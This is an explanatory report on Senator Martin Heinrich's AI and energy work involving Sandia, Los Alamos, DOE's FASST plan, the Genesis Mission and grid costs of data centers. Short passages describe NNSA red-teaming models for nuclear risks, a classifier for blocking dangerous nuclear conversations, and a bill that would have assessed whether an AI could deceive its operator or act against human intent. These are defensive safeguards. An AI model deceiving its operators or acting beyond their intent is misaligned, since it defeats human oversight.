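# Martin Heinrich on AI at the national laboratories and the Department of Energy

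## Heinrich's committee posts, the Energy Department and the electricity grid

Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, entered the US Senate in 2013 after two terms in the House of Representatives. He has an engineering degree from the University of Missouri. New Mexico has two of the three laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons, Sandia and Los Alamos. Much of Heinrich's work on AI concerns those laboratories and the US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns them. More recently, it has also concerned electricity. A large data center for AI can draw as much power as a city, and somebody has to pay for the lines and substations that supply it.

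### Heinrich's posts and what they let him do

In 2019 Heinrich and Rob Portman, then a Republican senator from Ohio, founded the Senate AI Caucus, an informal group of members interested in AI. A caucus can hold briefings and help a senator find cosponsors, but it cannot send a bill to the floor or spend money. The AI working group of 2023–24 also lacked those powers. Its members were Heinrich, then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They held closed forums with company heads, researchers and critics, and in May 2024 they published a policy roadmap that left most bills for the Senate's committees to write.

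Heinrich's formal power comes from his committee seats. He has sat on the Appropriations Committee since 2021, and since January 2025 he has been the ranking member of the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, the senior member from the minority party. The two committees do different jobs because Congress pays for programs in two steps. An authorization law permits an agency to run a program and usually caps its spending. An appropriation law then provides the money, normally for one year, and without it an authorized program can do little.

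Claims about money for AI often blur the difference between authorizing spending and providing the money. In an account of his record attached to *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich says that he backed a successful effort to have the defense act for fiscal year 2025 authorize more than $521 million for work on AI and autonomous systems. That sum is permission to spend, and Heinrich was one supporter among many. The office also credits him with putting $30 million into a 2025 appropriations bill for the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for university researchers. That bill would have provided actual money, but it never became law because Congress funded the year with a stopgap that largely carried over the previous year's spending. Heinrich's CREATE AI Act, a separate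 bill that he has had to introduce more than once, would authorize the same resource permanently.

The Energy Committee writes authorization bills for DOE's civilian programs and holds confirmation hearings for the energy secretary and members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid. The Armed Services Committee authorizes most nuclear weapons work in the annual defense bill. But a single appropriations bill funds the whole department, including the weapons laboratories, so Heinrich's seat on Appropriations probably matters more to the budgets of Sandia and Los Alamos than his better-known post on the Energy Committee.

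A ranking member also works under a chair, who decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, has been chair since January 2025. At a committee meeting in June 2026, Heinrich could only call for the committee to consider conservation bills, as Clark (2026) reported in *Heinrich Calls For Consideration Of Conservation Bills, Bipartisan Cooperation On ENR Legislation*. But a ranking member can still bargain. Heinrich and Lee, with Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, sponsored a bill to speed up permits for energy projects and other infrastructure, which the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources announced in *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*. More than 70 senators voted in November 2026 to move it past a procedural hurdle, according to Heatmap News'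 *Martin Heinrich on What's Next for Permitting Reform* (2026). President Trump signed it on December 3, as the White House announced in *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

Democrats won the Senate in the November 2026 elections and will hold 56 of its 100 seats from January 2027. As of early December, Heinrich was expected to become chair of the Energy Committee but had not yet been appointed. In *Los temas de Puerto Rico pasan a manos demócratas en el Congreso*, published in the Puerto Rican newspaper El Nuevo Día in the week of the election, Delgado (2026) reported that Heinrich would take over the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which has the main responsibility for Puerto Rico in the Senate, in January. Senate custom also favors Heinrich, who already leads the committee's Democrats. Seniority has historically carried the most weight in the choice of chairs,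 according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. But the parties make many of these decisions informally in the weeks after an election and formalize them only when the new Congress convenes, according to K&L Gates' guide *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

On December 3, Schumer named Heinrich one of three deputy secretaries of the Democratic conference, the body of all Democratic senators (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026). This is a new party post for him, and the announcement did not cover committee chairs.

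As chair, Heinrich would set the committee's agenda. In August 2026 he said that the GRID Savings Act, his bill to make data centers pay for their own grid connections, would be a top priority if he got the job (Siegel, 2026, *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*). In July Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, a strong supporter of natural gas and of American dominance in AI, was in line to lead the committee's Republicans, but that depended on Lee moving to another committee (Siegel, 2026, *Pennsylvania Republican eyes Energy and Natural Resources gavel*).

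A committee chair's powers are limited too. Jenner & Block note that most Senate committees require the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, four more than the Democrats will have. The new majorities will also be too small to override a presidential veto, as the Associated Press pointed out in a report ABC News carried as *Democrats plan to push clean energy to lower bills* (2026).

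### The Energy Department and its laboratories

DOE owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run nearly all of them. A subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell, for instance, manages Sandia. Ten of the laboratories, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois, do mostly unclassified research for the department's Office of Science. They build machines that few universities could afford, such as particle accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers, and outside scientists compete for time on them. Four more work mainly on nuclear power, renewable energy, fossil fuels and the cleanup of radioactive waste.

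The other three are Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore in California. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency inside DOE that began work in 2000 and looks after the nuclear stockpile. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive in each weapon. Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Sandia engineers most of the rest of the weapon, including the parts that arm it, fire it and keep it from going off by accident. Sandia dates from 1949 and has most of its staff in Albuquerque, with a second site in California.

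Much of the work at these three laboratories is classified, and the needs of the stockpile come first, but the laboratories also contribute to civilian science. In June 2024 Jen Gaudioso of Sandia testified before Congress's Joint Economic Committee, which Heinrich then chaired. Her statement, Gaudioso (2024), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, describes a Sandia material that later helped to remove radioactive contamination from wastewater at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and fuel cells that now power a passenger ferry in San Francisco Bay. Gaudioso argued that weapons work and general science benefit each other. As a laboratory employee, she has an interest in making that argument to Congress, but her examples are concrete.

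### Why weapons laboratories have supercomputers

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Until then, designers who changed a component or doubted an old one could set off a weapon under the Nevada desert and measure the result. Afterwards they had to rely on calculation and smaller experiments. Victor Reis, who ran DOE's weapons programs for much of the 1990s, gave the laboratories ten years to make the switch. Gaudioso quotes his warning that if the computers were not good enough by then, the country would have to return to testing, and "that will probably not be an option." The three weapons laboratories, computer companies and universities then built the necessary machines together under a program now called Advanced Simulation and Computing.

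A weapon simulation divides the device into a very large number of small cells. For each cell, the program calculates how pressure, temperature and motion change over a short time step, passes the results to the neighboring cells, and repeats. Smaller cells make the simulation more accurate but require much more computation, which is why the laboratories keep asking for bigger machines. Halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions produces eight times as many cells, and the time steps usually have to be half as long as well, so the computer does about 16 times as much work.

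Scientists check the programs against records from more than a thousand past American tests and new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Each year the laboratory directors use this evidence to report on the condition of the stockpile and whether any weapon needs a test.

AI can eliminate much of the computing. Suppose engineers want to know how a part behaves across many combinations of temperature, age and manufacturing flaws. They can run the full simulation for, for example, a thousand combinations and train a neural network on the inputs and results. The network, called a surrogate model, can then estimate the result for a new combination in a fraction of a second, where the full simulation might take hours or days. This lets engineers search through millions of cases and run the full simulation only for the few that look important.

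A surrogate repeats any error in the simulations it was trained on, and it can be badly wrong, without any sign, on a case unlike those in its training data. This matters more than usual for nuclear weapons because researchers cannot settle a doubtful answer with a nuclear test explosion. They therefore still use the physics programs, but AI reduces how often they need to run them.

Sandia has done AI research since at least the early 1980s, according to Gaudioso. Sandia and a German research center recently developed MALA, a program that uses machine learning to speed up calculations of how materials behave. Anyone may use it. The three weapons laboratories were working with the chip company Cerebras to bring AI into the simulations they run for the stockpile. Gaudioso described that project's effect on weapons work as still to come. Weeks earlier, DOE had announced FASST, a much larger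 plan to build AI models for science and security across all its laboratories.

### How a data center connects to the grid, and who regulates it

A company that wants to build a large data center first asks the local utility for a connection and states how much power it will need, often hundreds of megawatts. Engineers at the utility and any regional grid operator then study whether the existing lines, transformers and power plants can carry the extra demand. If they can't, the engineers list the upgrades needed. The company and the utility sign an agreement that says who builds what and who pays, and the company provides a deposit or another guarantee. The power flows once the work is finished.

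Some upgrades serve only the new customer, such as a short line to the data center's gate, and the utility can fairly easily charge that customer for them. It is harder to divide the cost of equipment that other people also use. A utility normally recovers the cost of a stronger transmission line, plus a profit, over several decades through the rates that all its customers pay. In a hypothetical case, a utility builds shared lines for a data center and has to collect $30 million a year for them. If the data center pays $20 million, the other customers owe the remaining $10 million, or $10 a year for each of a million households. If the company cancels the project after the lines are built, each household owes $30 a year.

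A data center may also lower everyone else's rates if it pays its full share and stays for decades, because it helps cover the fixed costs of the whole grid. Grid upgrades are only one part of a household's bill, which also depends on fuel prices and overall demand for power. A rule on connection costs would therefore not by itself guarantee cheaper electricity.

FERC regulates transmission between states and wholesale power sales, in which generators sell to utilities, while state commissions regulate local wires and retail sales to homes and businesses. Most of Texas runs its own grid, largely outside FERC's control. A power plant that joins the interstate grid follows FERC's rules, which require studies, financial commitments and payment for upgrades. A data center is a retail customer, however large, and states have traditionally regulated its connection.

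The Trump administration has pushed to change that. In October 2025 DOE asked FERC to take charge of large users that connect directly to the interstate transmission system. According to the law firm White & Case, the proposal covered users of 20 megawatts or more and made them pay the full cost of the network upgrades they need. FERC moved more cautiously. In December 2025 it ruled on data centers that sit beside a power plant in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, the commission claimed authority over the plant's connection and the interstate transmission service, but it left open the wider question of connecting retail customers and affirmed that states have "exclusive authority" over the terms of retail sales.

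On June 18, 2026 (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation*, 2026), FERC opened proceedings against six regional grid operators. The operators had 60 days to show that their rules were fair without specific provisions for large users, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. Writing a national rule instead would have taken longer and almost certainly have ended in court over the limits of FERC's powers, as Latitude Media noted in *FERC to grid operators connect large loads to transmission faster*.

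The permitting law that Heinrich co-wrote gives federal regulators more authority to approve the routes of certain large transmission lines and to oversee utility planning, and it includes provisions meant to make data centers pay for the upgrades they need, according to Geman (2026) in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*. Federal agencies must now implement those provisions, and Geman expects companies and utilities to lobby hard over the details.

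## The case for Sandia and Los Alamos as centers of AI

Heinrich argued for a bigger national role for the laboratories before AI became a major subject in Congress. In May 2021, he and senators of both parties urged Senate leaders to give DOE and its laboratories more weight in a research bill that later became the CHIPS and Science Act, according to his office's *Senator Heinrich’s Support for Sandia National Laboratories*. He made the same argument about AI on June 4, 2024, when Gaudioso, who directs computing research at Sandia, testified before the Joint Economic Committee.

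### What Heinrich said in June 2024

Heinrich made his case for the laboratories in his questions to Gaudioso at the hearing. He noted that laboratories like Sandia had long contributed to new technology, then asked, taking their role in AI for granted, "How has that prepared them to steward AI development?" His prepared remarks, the Joint Economic Committee's *Opening Remarks for Hearing* (2024), discussed jobs, research money and limits on the use of AI, but mentioned neither Sandia nor Los Alamos.

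Gaudioso answered that the laboratories had a history of work on AI algorithms and could use the computers they had built for simulation to develop large models. She also said they had the largest scientific workforce in the free world, and scientific data that companies lacked. Companies had trained ChatGPT and similar models on internet text, and she expected models trained on DOE's data to do much more for research.

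Heinrich replied that some of his colleagues still thought of AI as "a really elegant chatbot." He was more interested in combining a language model with models trained on scientific data, so that researchers could use ordinary language to look for new alloys, molecules and drugs. He said materials science was normally "incredibly slow," and he thought AI would change that dramatically. Gaudioso, a chemist, compared a chemistry model to a student intern who knew all the world's trusted chemistry. But she told another senator that research into what makes a model trustworthy was still at an early stage.

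Heinrich then asked how the laboratories' data gave the United States "a leg up over some of our competitors." Gaudioso said that most of the laboratories' scientific data is public, and that their advantage is that the scientists who produced it know how to interpret it and prepare it for AI. The exception is national security data, such as the data Sandia uses to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic reentry vehicles. The laboratories could use this data to train closed models for government work.

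In open science, a foreign competitor can use much of the same data, so the American advantage depends on keeping the people who understand it. In September 2024 Helena Fu, who ran DOE's office for critical and emerging technologies, told the Senate Energy Committee that companies paid "quite a lot more" than the laboratories. Shaun Gleason, a manager at Oak Ridge, said that he could not think of specific people he had lost to other countries but that his laboratory lost many to American industry. He said that those who stayed long-term cared about the work. Gleason also warned that people underestimate how much work it takes to organize and label data before a model can learn from it. Heinrich belonged to the committee but did not speak at that hearing.

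### The machines in New Mexico

Los Alamos's main AI machine is Venado, a supercomputer it built with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia and opened in April 2024. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips and 920 Grace chips, according to insideHPC's *Los Alamos Announces Nvidia-HPE AI Supercomputer ‘Venado’* (2024). A Grace Hopper chip combines a conventional processor with a graphics processor, which does most of the computation in training and running large AI models. The Grace chips have only conventional processors. Venado can therefore run physics simulations and AI models side by side.

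Venado was never the most powerful machine in the country. Before it opened, Los Alamos's director acknowledged in *Why we need supercomputers — and electricity* (Mason, 2024) that Oak Ridge had the fastest computer in the world. By August 2025 Venado ranked 19th.

Scientists used Venado for unclassified research during its first year. Los Alamos then moved it to a classified network, as it had always planned, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). Researchers at the NNSA laboratories now share it for national security work. The move made Venado more useful for weapons research but put it out of reach of most university scientists.

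Sandia's two best-known AI machines are more experimental. Hala Point, which it developed with Intel, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons in a case about the size of a microwave oven. It is a neuromorphic computer, which means its design loosely imitates the brain. Each neuron sends a short signal to others only after it receives enough input, so the machine uses little power when few neurons are active. In 2024 Gaudioso described Hala Point as probably the largest neuromorphic computer. Sandia uses it to research large-scale brain-based computing, and the lab's AI projects also include brain-inspired monitoring of the electricity grid. The well-known commercial language models run on different hardware, so Hala Point's neuron count doesn't indicate how well Sandia could train or run one.

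The other machine, Kingfisher, is a cluster of computers from Cerebras. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, which chipmakers normally cut into many separate chips. This lets data travel between the processor's parts without leaving the silicon. Sandia Lab News' *DOE launches Genesis Mission to transform American science and innovation* describes Kingfisher and Hala Point as energy-efficient AI hardware for national security, including work on nuclear deterrence.

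Gaudioso told the June 2024 hearing that a team from the three weapons laboratories and Cerebras had used the company's processors to run molecular dynamics simulations 179 times faster than the world's leading supercomputer could. Molecular dynamics is a method of calculating how atoms move. The program works out the forces on every atom, moves each one very slightly, and repeats. Each step covers roughly a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating even a brief chemical process takes an enormous number of steps.

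Adding processors to a conventional supercomputer doesn't speed this up much. Each step depends on the one before it, so the steps have to run in order. The atoms can be divided among the processors, but the processors then have to exchange results after every step, and these exchanges take up more of the time as processors are added. The exchanges are much quicker on a single wafer. At 179 times the speed, a six-month simulation finishes in about a day. Gaudioso expected this to help researchers who study catalysts and energy storage, because they could follow the atoms for much longer.

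The result is impressive, but it concerns one type of physics calculation, which need not involve AI. It does not mean that Cerebras's processors train or run language models 179 times faster than other machines, or that Sandia is ahead of the companies that build those models.

### Agreements with AI companies

The laboratories built these machines with companies and now use companies' AI models as well. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones, on its classified network. The arrangement supports part of Heinrich's argument, because scientists need a secure computer to run a commercial model on secret weapons data. But Los Alamos turned to a company for a leading general-purpose model.

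Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* also proposes using the laboratory's experimental data, including data from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class AI models" for defense and research. The proposal includes no cost or timetable. Its contact is one of the laboratory's government affairs advisers, so it is best read as a request for support.

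Heinrich does not seem to have commented publicly on the use of OpenAI's model at Los Alamos.

### Testing AI models for nuclear knowledge

The laboratories' strongest claim to a special role in AI is probably their ability to check models built by others. A company can ask its own chatbot how to make a nuclear weapon, but its staff may not know whether the answer is right, and much of the information they would need to check it is secret. NNSA and its laboratories employ people who can judge whether such an answer is correct.

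In *Testimony of Helena Fu* (2024), her written evidence for the September 2024 hearing, Fu reported that DOE was red teaming AI models, or deliberately trying to make them produce dangerous or faulty answers. It was also assessing whether people could misuse AI to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. In oral testimony, printed in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), she said NNSA had begun working on the problem before President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It tested proprietary and open models, and paired data scientists with nuclear and radiological experts to compare what the models could do. DOE was also working on an agreement to share this expertise with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. Fu did not give any test results.

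By August 2025 NNSA was helping to block dangerous conversations as well as measure the risk. *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had worked with NNSA and DOE laboratories on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. It is meant to stop a user who wants to build a radioactive "dirty bomb," for example, without stopping a student of nuclear engineering. The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. That figure does not show how many of the errors were missed dangerous conversations, which matter far more than harmless ones flagged by mistake.

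Heinrich supported this kind of work in general terms. In its May 2024 roadmap, his AI working group listed NNSA testbeds and tools for evaluating models among its priorities for defense-related AI funding. A testbed is a controlled setting, with its own computers and data, where specialists can try out a system. The group also asked for money to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could make worse.

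New Mexico's other senator, Ben Ray Luján, introduced the bill that came closest to putting such testing into law. His TEST AI Act, introduced in October 2023, would have had DOE and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, set up testbeds together, with classified ones where necessary. Luján consulted Sandia and Los Alamos while writing it, according to his office's *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems*. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill, but it stalled before a full Senate vote, according to CDO Magazine's *Senate Reintroduces Bill for AI Testbed Program* (2025).

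There is no clear evidence that Heinrich sponsored the TEST AI Act. Luján announced the 2023 bill with one Democratic and three Republican colleagues, and Heinrich was not among them. ProPublica's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023) counts a second Democratic cosponsor but does not name them, so he may have signed on. Luján introduced the bill again in May 2025 with Dick Durbin of Illinois, Peter Welch of Vermont and two Republicans, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Luján Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing* (2025). AIP's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST) AI Act* (2025) lists only those four cosponsors and no action on the bill after its introduction.

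### Money and jobs

Heinrich's office makes much bigger claims about Sandia's growth than about its AI. Sandia's workforce in New Mexico grew 41%, from 9,474 employees in 2013, Heinrich's first year in the Senate, to 13,361 in 2023. Its DOE budget rose from $1.59 billion in fiscal year 2013 to $3.02 billion in fiscal year 2024. His office presents both increases as results of his work.

Heinrich pushed for the money, but it is hard to say how much of the growth he caused. Inflation accounts for a good part of the budget increase, because consumer prices rose by about a third over the period. Presidents and Congresses of both parties also spent heavily on modernizing nuclear weapons, which would have brought work to Sandia under almost any senator. He joined the Appropriations Committee only in 2021.

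Very little of the money Heinrich claims credit for is identifiably for AI. The projects his office lists include $195 million to refurbish the W80 warhead, $66.9 million to operate the Z machine, which Sandia uses for fusion and weapons research, and $22.5 million for a plant that makes radiation-resistant microchips. His office mentions AI once, as an example of what Sandia's scientists study with the 5 to 6% of the budget that the laboratory reserves for research of its own choosing. That fund grew from about $202 million in 2021 to $231 million in 2023. It also pays for research on subjects such as new energy sources and drug-resistant bacteria, and the office does not say how much goes to AI. The 3,887 added jobs presumably include some in AI, but the office does not say how many.

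At an Appropriations subcommittee hearing on NNSA's 2027 budget on April 29, 2026, Heinrich told the agency's head, Brandon Williams, that he was "really proud to help grow the budget, more importantly, the workforce" at Los Alamos. He then asked when NNSA would finish its report on housing in the town of Los Alamos, which sits on a mesa with little room to build. Heinrich had put language in the 2026 spending bill asking the agency to look for solutions, including offices in nearby communities. He also pressed Williams on a stalled cleanup of chromium pollution that worried the neighboring Pueblo of San Ildefonso, and asked how NNSA could work with the private fusion companies that had started facilities in New Mexico to partner with Sandia.

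According to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich Presses NNSA Administrators on Los Alamos Housing Supply* (2026), AI came up only when Heinrich praised the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's program for AI in science, and said that Sandia was excited about it. Housing still matters for AI, because a laboratory that pays less than its competitors will find it even harder to recruit AI researchers if they cannot find housing.

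### Home-state interest

A skeptic could reasonably see all this as a senator looking after local employers. Sandia is one of the three largest employers in New Mexico and spent more than $592 million with businesses in the state in 2023. The people who make the technical case for the two laboratories mostly work for them. Other senators do the same for their own states. At the September 2024 hearing, Durbin praised Argonne's new supercomputer, Aurora. DOE's most powerful machines are at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore, all outside New Mexico. It is hard to see why Sandia or Los Alamos should lead in open scientific research.

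The case is much stronger for national security work. The two laboratories have secret weapons data, experts who can tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, and secure computers on which those experts can use the data. No AI company has all of these, and an ordinary university could not easily acquire them. Gaudioso also told the committee that Sandia considers what companies are unlikely to supply when it chooses its AI research. This reduces the risk of paying twice for the same technology. But Livermore, in California, has the same kinds of data, experts and computers, so these advantages are a reason to do the work at the weapons laboratories and only partly a reason to do it in New Mexico.

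Using secret data in this way also creates a risk of theft, which Heinrich did not raise in his exchange with Gaudioso. At the September 2024 hearing John Barrasso of Wyoming, then the Energy Committee's senior Republican, cited a report by the security company Strider Technologies on Chinese recruitment at Los Alamos. Barrasso said that China had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals who worked there between 1987 and 2021, and that they had helped its military after they went home. Fu replied to such concerns by saying that DOE screens foreign researchers and restricts what they can work on. A model trained on weapons data would need even stronger protection, because anyone who copied it might get in a single file information that would otherwise take a spy many years to collect.

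## Energy Department AI programs, from the 2020 law to FASST and the Genesis Mission

DOE's AI research is based partly on a law that Heinrich helped write. In May 2019 he, Portman and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The bill would have authorized $2.2 billion over five years for AI research and education at several agencies, and DOE would have built AI computing facilities, mainly for government and university researchers.

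Congress passed a modified version of the bill as part of the defense law for fiscal year 2021, under the name National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Heinrich shares the credit with Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Science Committee, who had introduced a similar bill that supplied much of the final wording.

### What the 2020 law gave DOE

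Section 5501 of the defense law requires the energy secretary to run an AI research program across the department's offices. DOE must fund work on topics such as using AI to improve large simulations, analyzing data from experiments, designing computer hardware for AI and making AI systems more trustworthy. It must also make the laboratories' supercomputers available for AI research and upgrade them where necessary.

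The law authorized up to $200 million for the program in fiscal year 2021, rising to about $262 million in 2025, for a maximum of roughly $1.15 billion in all. It did not require DOE to build large AI models of its own, an idea that came with FASST.

### The four parts of FASST

DOE proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) in 2024, under President Biden. Helena Fu of DOE explained it at the U.S. Senate hearing that September. Charlie McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos, had come out of retirement to work on it with Fu and the laboratories. He died the week before the hearing.

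The plan began with data. DOE's laboratories produce huge amounts of it, but a model can do little with temperature readings if nobody has recorded the units, the instrument and the experimental conditions. As an example from outside the laboratories, Fu cited the long environmental reviews that federal agencies write of proposed projects, which usually end up in binders on a shelf. DOE had digitized millions of pages of them so that programmers could build tools to speed up permits. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge called data preparation the least exciting but most important part of FASST.

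DOE also wanted new computers and the software to train very large models on them. Gleason told the Senate hearing that Oak Ridge had worked with Microsoft and the chip company AMD on software that could train a model with a trillion parameters on Frontier, its largest machine. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. A model of that size would still be limited by the quality of its training data.

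The models were the most ambitious part. Like Gaudioso in June, Fu contrasted them with ChatGPT. DOE would train its models on scientific data of known origin, and she expected them to follow the laws of physics and biology. Good data makes that more likely but does not guarantee it, so researchers would still have to check the results, as they do with surrogate models.

Finally, researchers would adapt the general models to particular jobs by training them further on smaller datasets. One job Fu suggested was controlling the electricity grid, where she said a mistake means "lights on or lights off." Laboratories were already using AI for related work, such as Sandia's development of ways to monitor pipelines in places inspectors can't easily visit.

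### The Manchin–Murkowski bill

FASST needed money from Congress. On July 10, 2024, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, then chair of the Energy Committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced S. 4664 to authorize the program. The bill's original text, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), authorized $12 billion over five years. The yearly amount, $2.4 billion, was about ten times the yearly average in the 2020 law.

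The bill would have required DOE to develop, within three years, "best-in-class" foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) for open science and for national security. It would also have required DOE to set up testbeds for new AI hardware and software. At least eight national laboratories would have hosted AI research centers, each receiving at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. Eight centers at the minimum funding would have cost $240 million a year, and the bill reserved another tenth of the money for education and training. That would have left about $1.9 billion a year for everything else, including the computers. Sandia and Los Alamos could have competed for centers but were not guaranteed any.

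The bill went well beyond NNSA's existing work testing AI models for nuclear risks. It would have required DOE to list the AI risks relevant to its work and create a program to evaluate and reduce them, in consultation with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others. The list would have had to cover whether AI could help someone make malware, chemical weapons or biological weapons, and whether an AI system could deceive its operator or act on its own in ways that conflict with what people intend. Few bills in Congress in 2024 dealt so directly with the possibility of losing control of an AI system.

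The Energy Committee rewrote the bill before sending it to the full Senate on November 21, 2024. The committee's version of the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) kept the four parts of FASST, the eight centers and a requirement to hire and train at least 500 researchers. But its section on FASST no longer authorized a specific sum, dropping the $2.4 billion a year, the $30 million minimum for each center and the share for education. Appropriators could still have funded the program, but its supporters could not have cited an amount set in law.

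Most of the additions concerned security and energy. At least one center would have had to work on applied energy, such as nuclear power or renewables, and DOE would have had to consider spreading the centers across regions. The committee expanded the list of AI risks to include hackers stealing or corrupting data and added a catch-all for unforeseen risks. A new section would have required DOE's counterintelligence office to set a policy for assessing the risk posed by visitors from countries such as China. According to the rewritten bill, the laboratories gave about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their sites, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia.

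The full Senate never voted on the bill. It died when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Manchin retired at the same time.

### Heinrich's part in FASST

Heinrich sat on the committee that approved the bill, but there is little evidence that he did much for FASST. He was not one of the two senators who introduced S. 4664. He did not speak at the September 2024 hearing, though he may have sent the witnesses written questions afterwards. He does not seem to have issued a statement or letter supporting FASST by name.

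Heinrich was an early supporter of FASST's main ideas, but DOE designed the program, and Manchin and Murkowski wrote the bill for it. In a May 2024 roadmap, he and three colleagues called for a research effort across the government, including DOE, and for work to make federal data ready for AI. At the June 2024 hearing, he argued for connecting language models to models trained on scientific data, which is close to the FASST proposal.

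### What the Genesis Mission kept and changed

The Trump administration dropped the name FASST but brought back much of the plan. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, led by DOE with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* (2025). The order requires DOE to build a platform that combines its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models and automated laboratories. The Manchin–Murkowski bill had already listed such laboratories, which it called "self-driving labs," among the tools that DOE should support.

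One change is the Genesis Mission's goal. The program is supposed to "double the productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade, as quoted in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP advises Congress to require concrete goals from the program and then support it. This is sensible because there is no agreed way to measure the productivity of science as a whole. It is much easier to tell whether researchers have found, for example, a better material for a fusion reactor.

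The program also depends more on companies and other agencies. By November 2026, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The $5 billion is probably not all new money for science. The agencies pledged it in July 2026, the same day the White House's science adviser told lawmakers that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

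The Genesis Mission has a weaker legal basis than the FASST bill Manchin and Murkowski wanted, because a later president can revoke an executive order without Congress. The order also sets security rules for the platform but, unlike the bill, does not provide for work on deceptive or uncontrolled AI.

New Mexico has done fairly well in the program. In July 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath 2026) reported that the two laboratories would lead 13 projects, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. By October, DOE had chosen 297 projects nationwide in the program's first year, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (Department of Energy 2026).

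### The dispute over Genesis money

Some of the first money for this work came from the Republican tax and spending law of July 2025, which gave DOE $150 million to prepare the laboratories' data for AI and start building models for science. Heinrich and every other Democratic senator voted against the law, but it also cut taxes, Medicaid and clean energy subsidies, so his vote is not evidence of his view of the AI money.

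For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new DOE office for AI and quantum technology. It proposed to take that sum from the Office of Science, which pays for most of the department's basic research. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the Office of Science's budget would have dropped from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. The two offices together would have received $8.34 billion, about 1% more than the Office of Science had in 2026. Researchers in other fields therefore had good reason to worry. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs Genesis, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the program.

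Neither chamber's spending bill would pay for the new office. The House bill instead gives the Office of Science $8.525 billion and increases support for AI within that total, including for Genesis, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary*. The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft on November 12, 2026 (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The draft would cap funding for Genesis-related work in three DOE offices at about $467.8 million, according to Wilkinson. That is less than a fifth of what the Manchin–Murkowski bill would have allowed for FASST each year.

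In early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a final bill. DOE was running on a stopgap that kept funding at 2026 levels and was due to expire on December 11. Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting the program and that it could not reach its full scale "without Congress making it their own."

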